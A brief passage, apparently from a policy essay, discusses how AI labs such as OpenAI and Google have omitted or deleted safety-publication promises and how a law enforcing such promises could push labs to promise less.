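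OpenAI still has the older framework, so it has not withdrawn those promises, but it left them out of the document that the state can enforce. A law that held labs to their promises to publish would give labs the same incentive to promise less. Google deleted its own promise in 2025 without that incentive.
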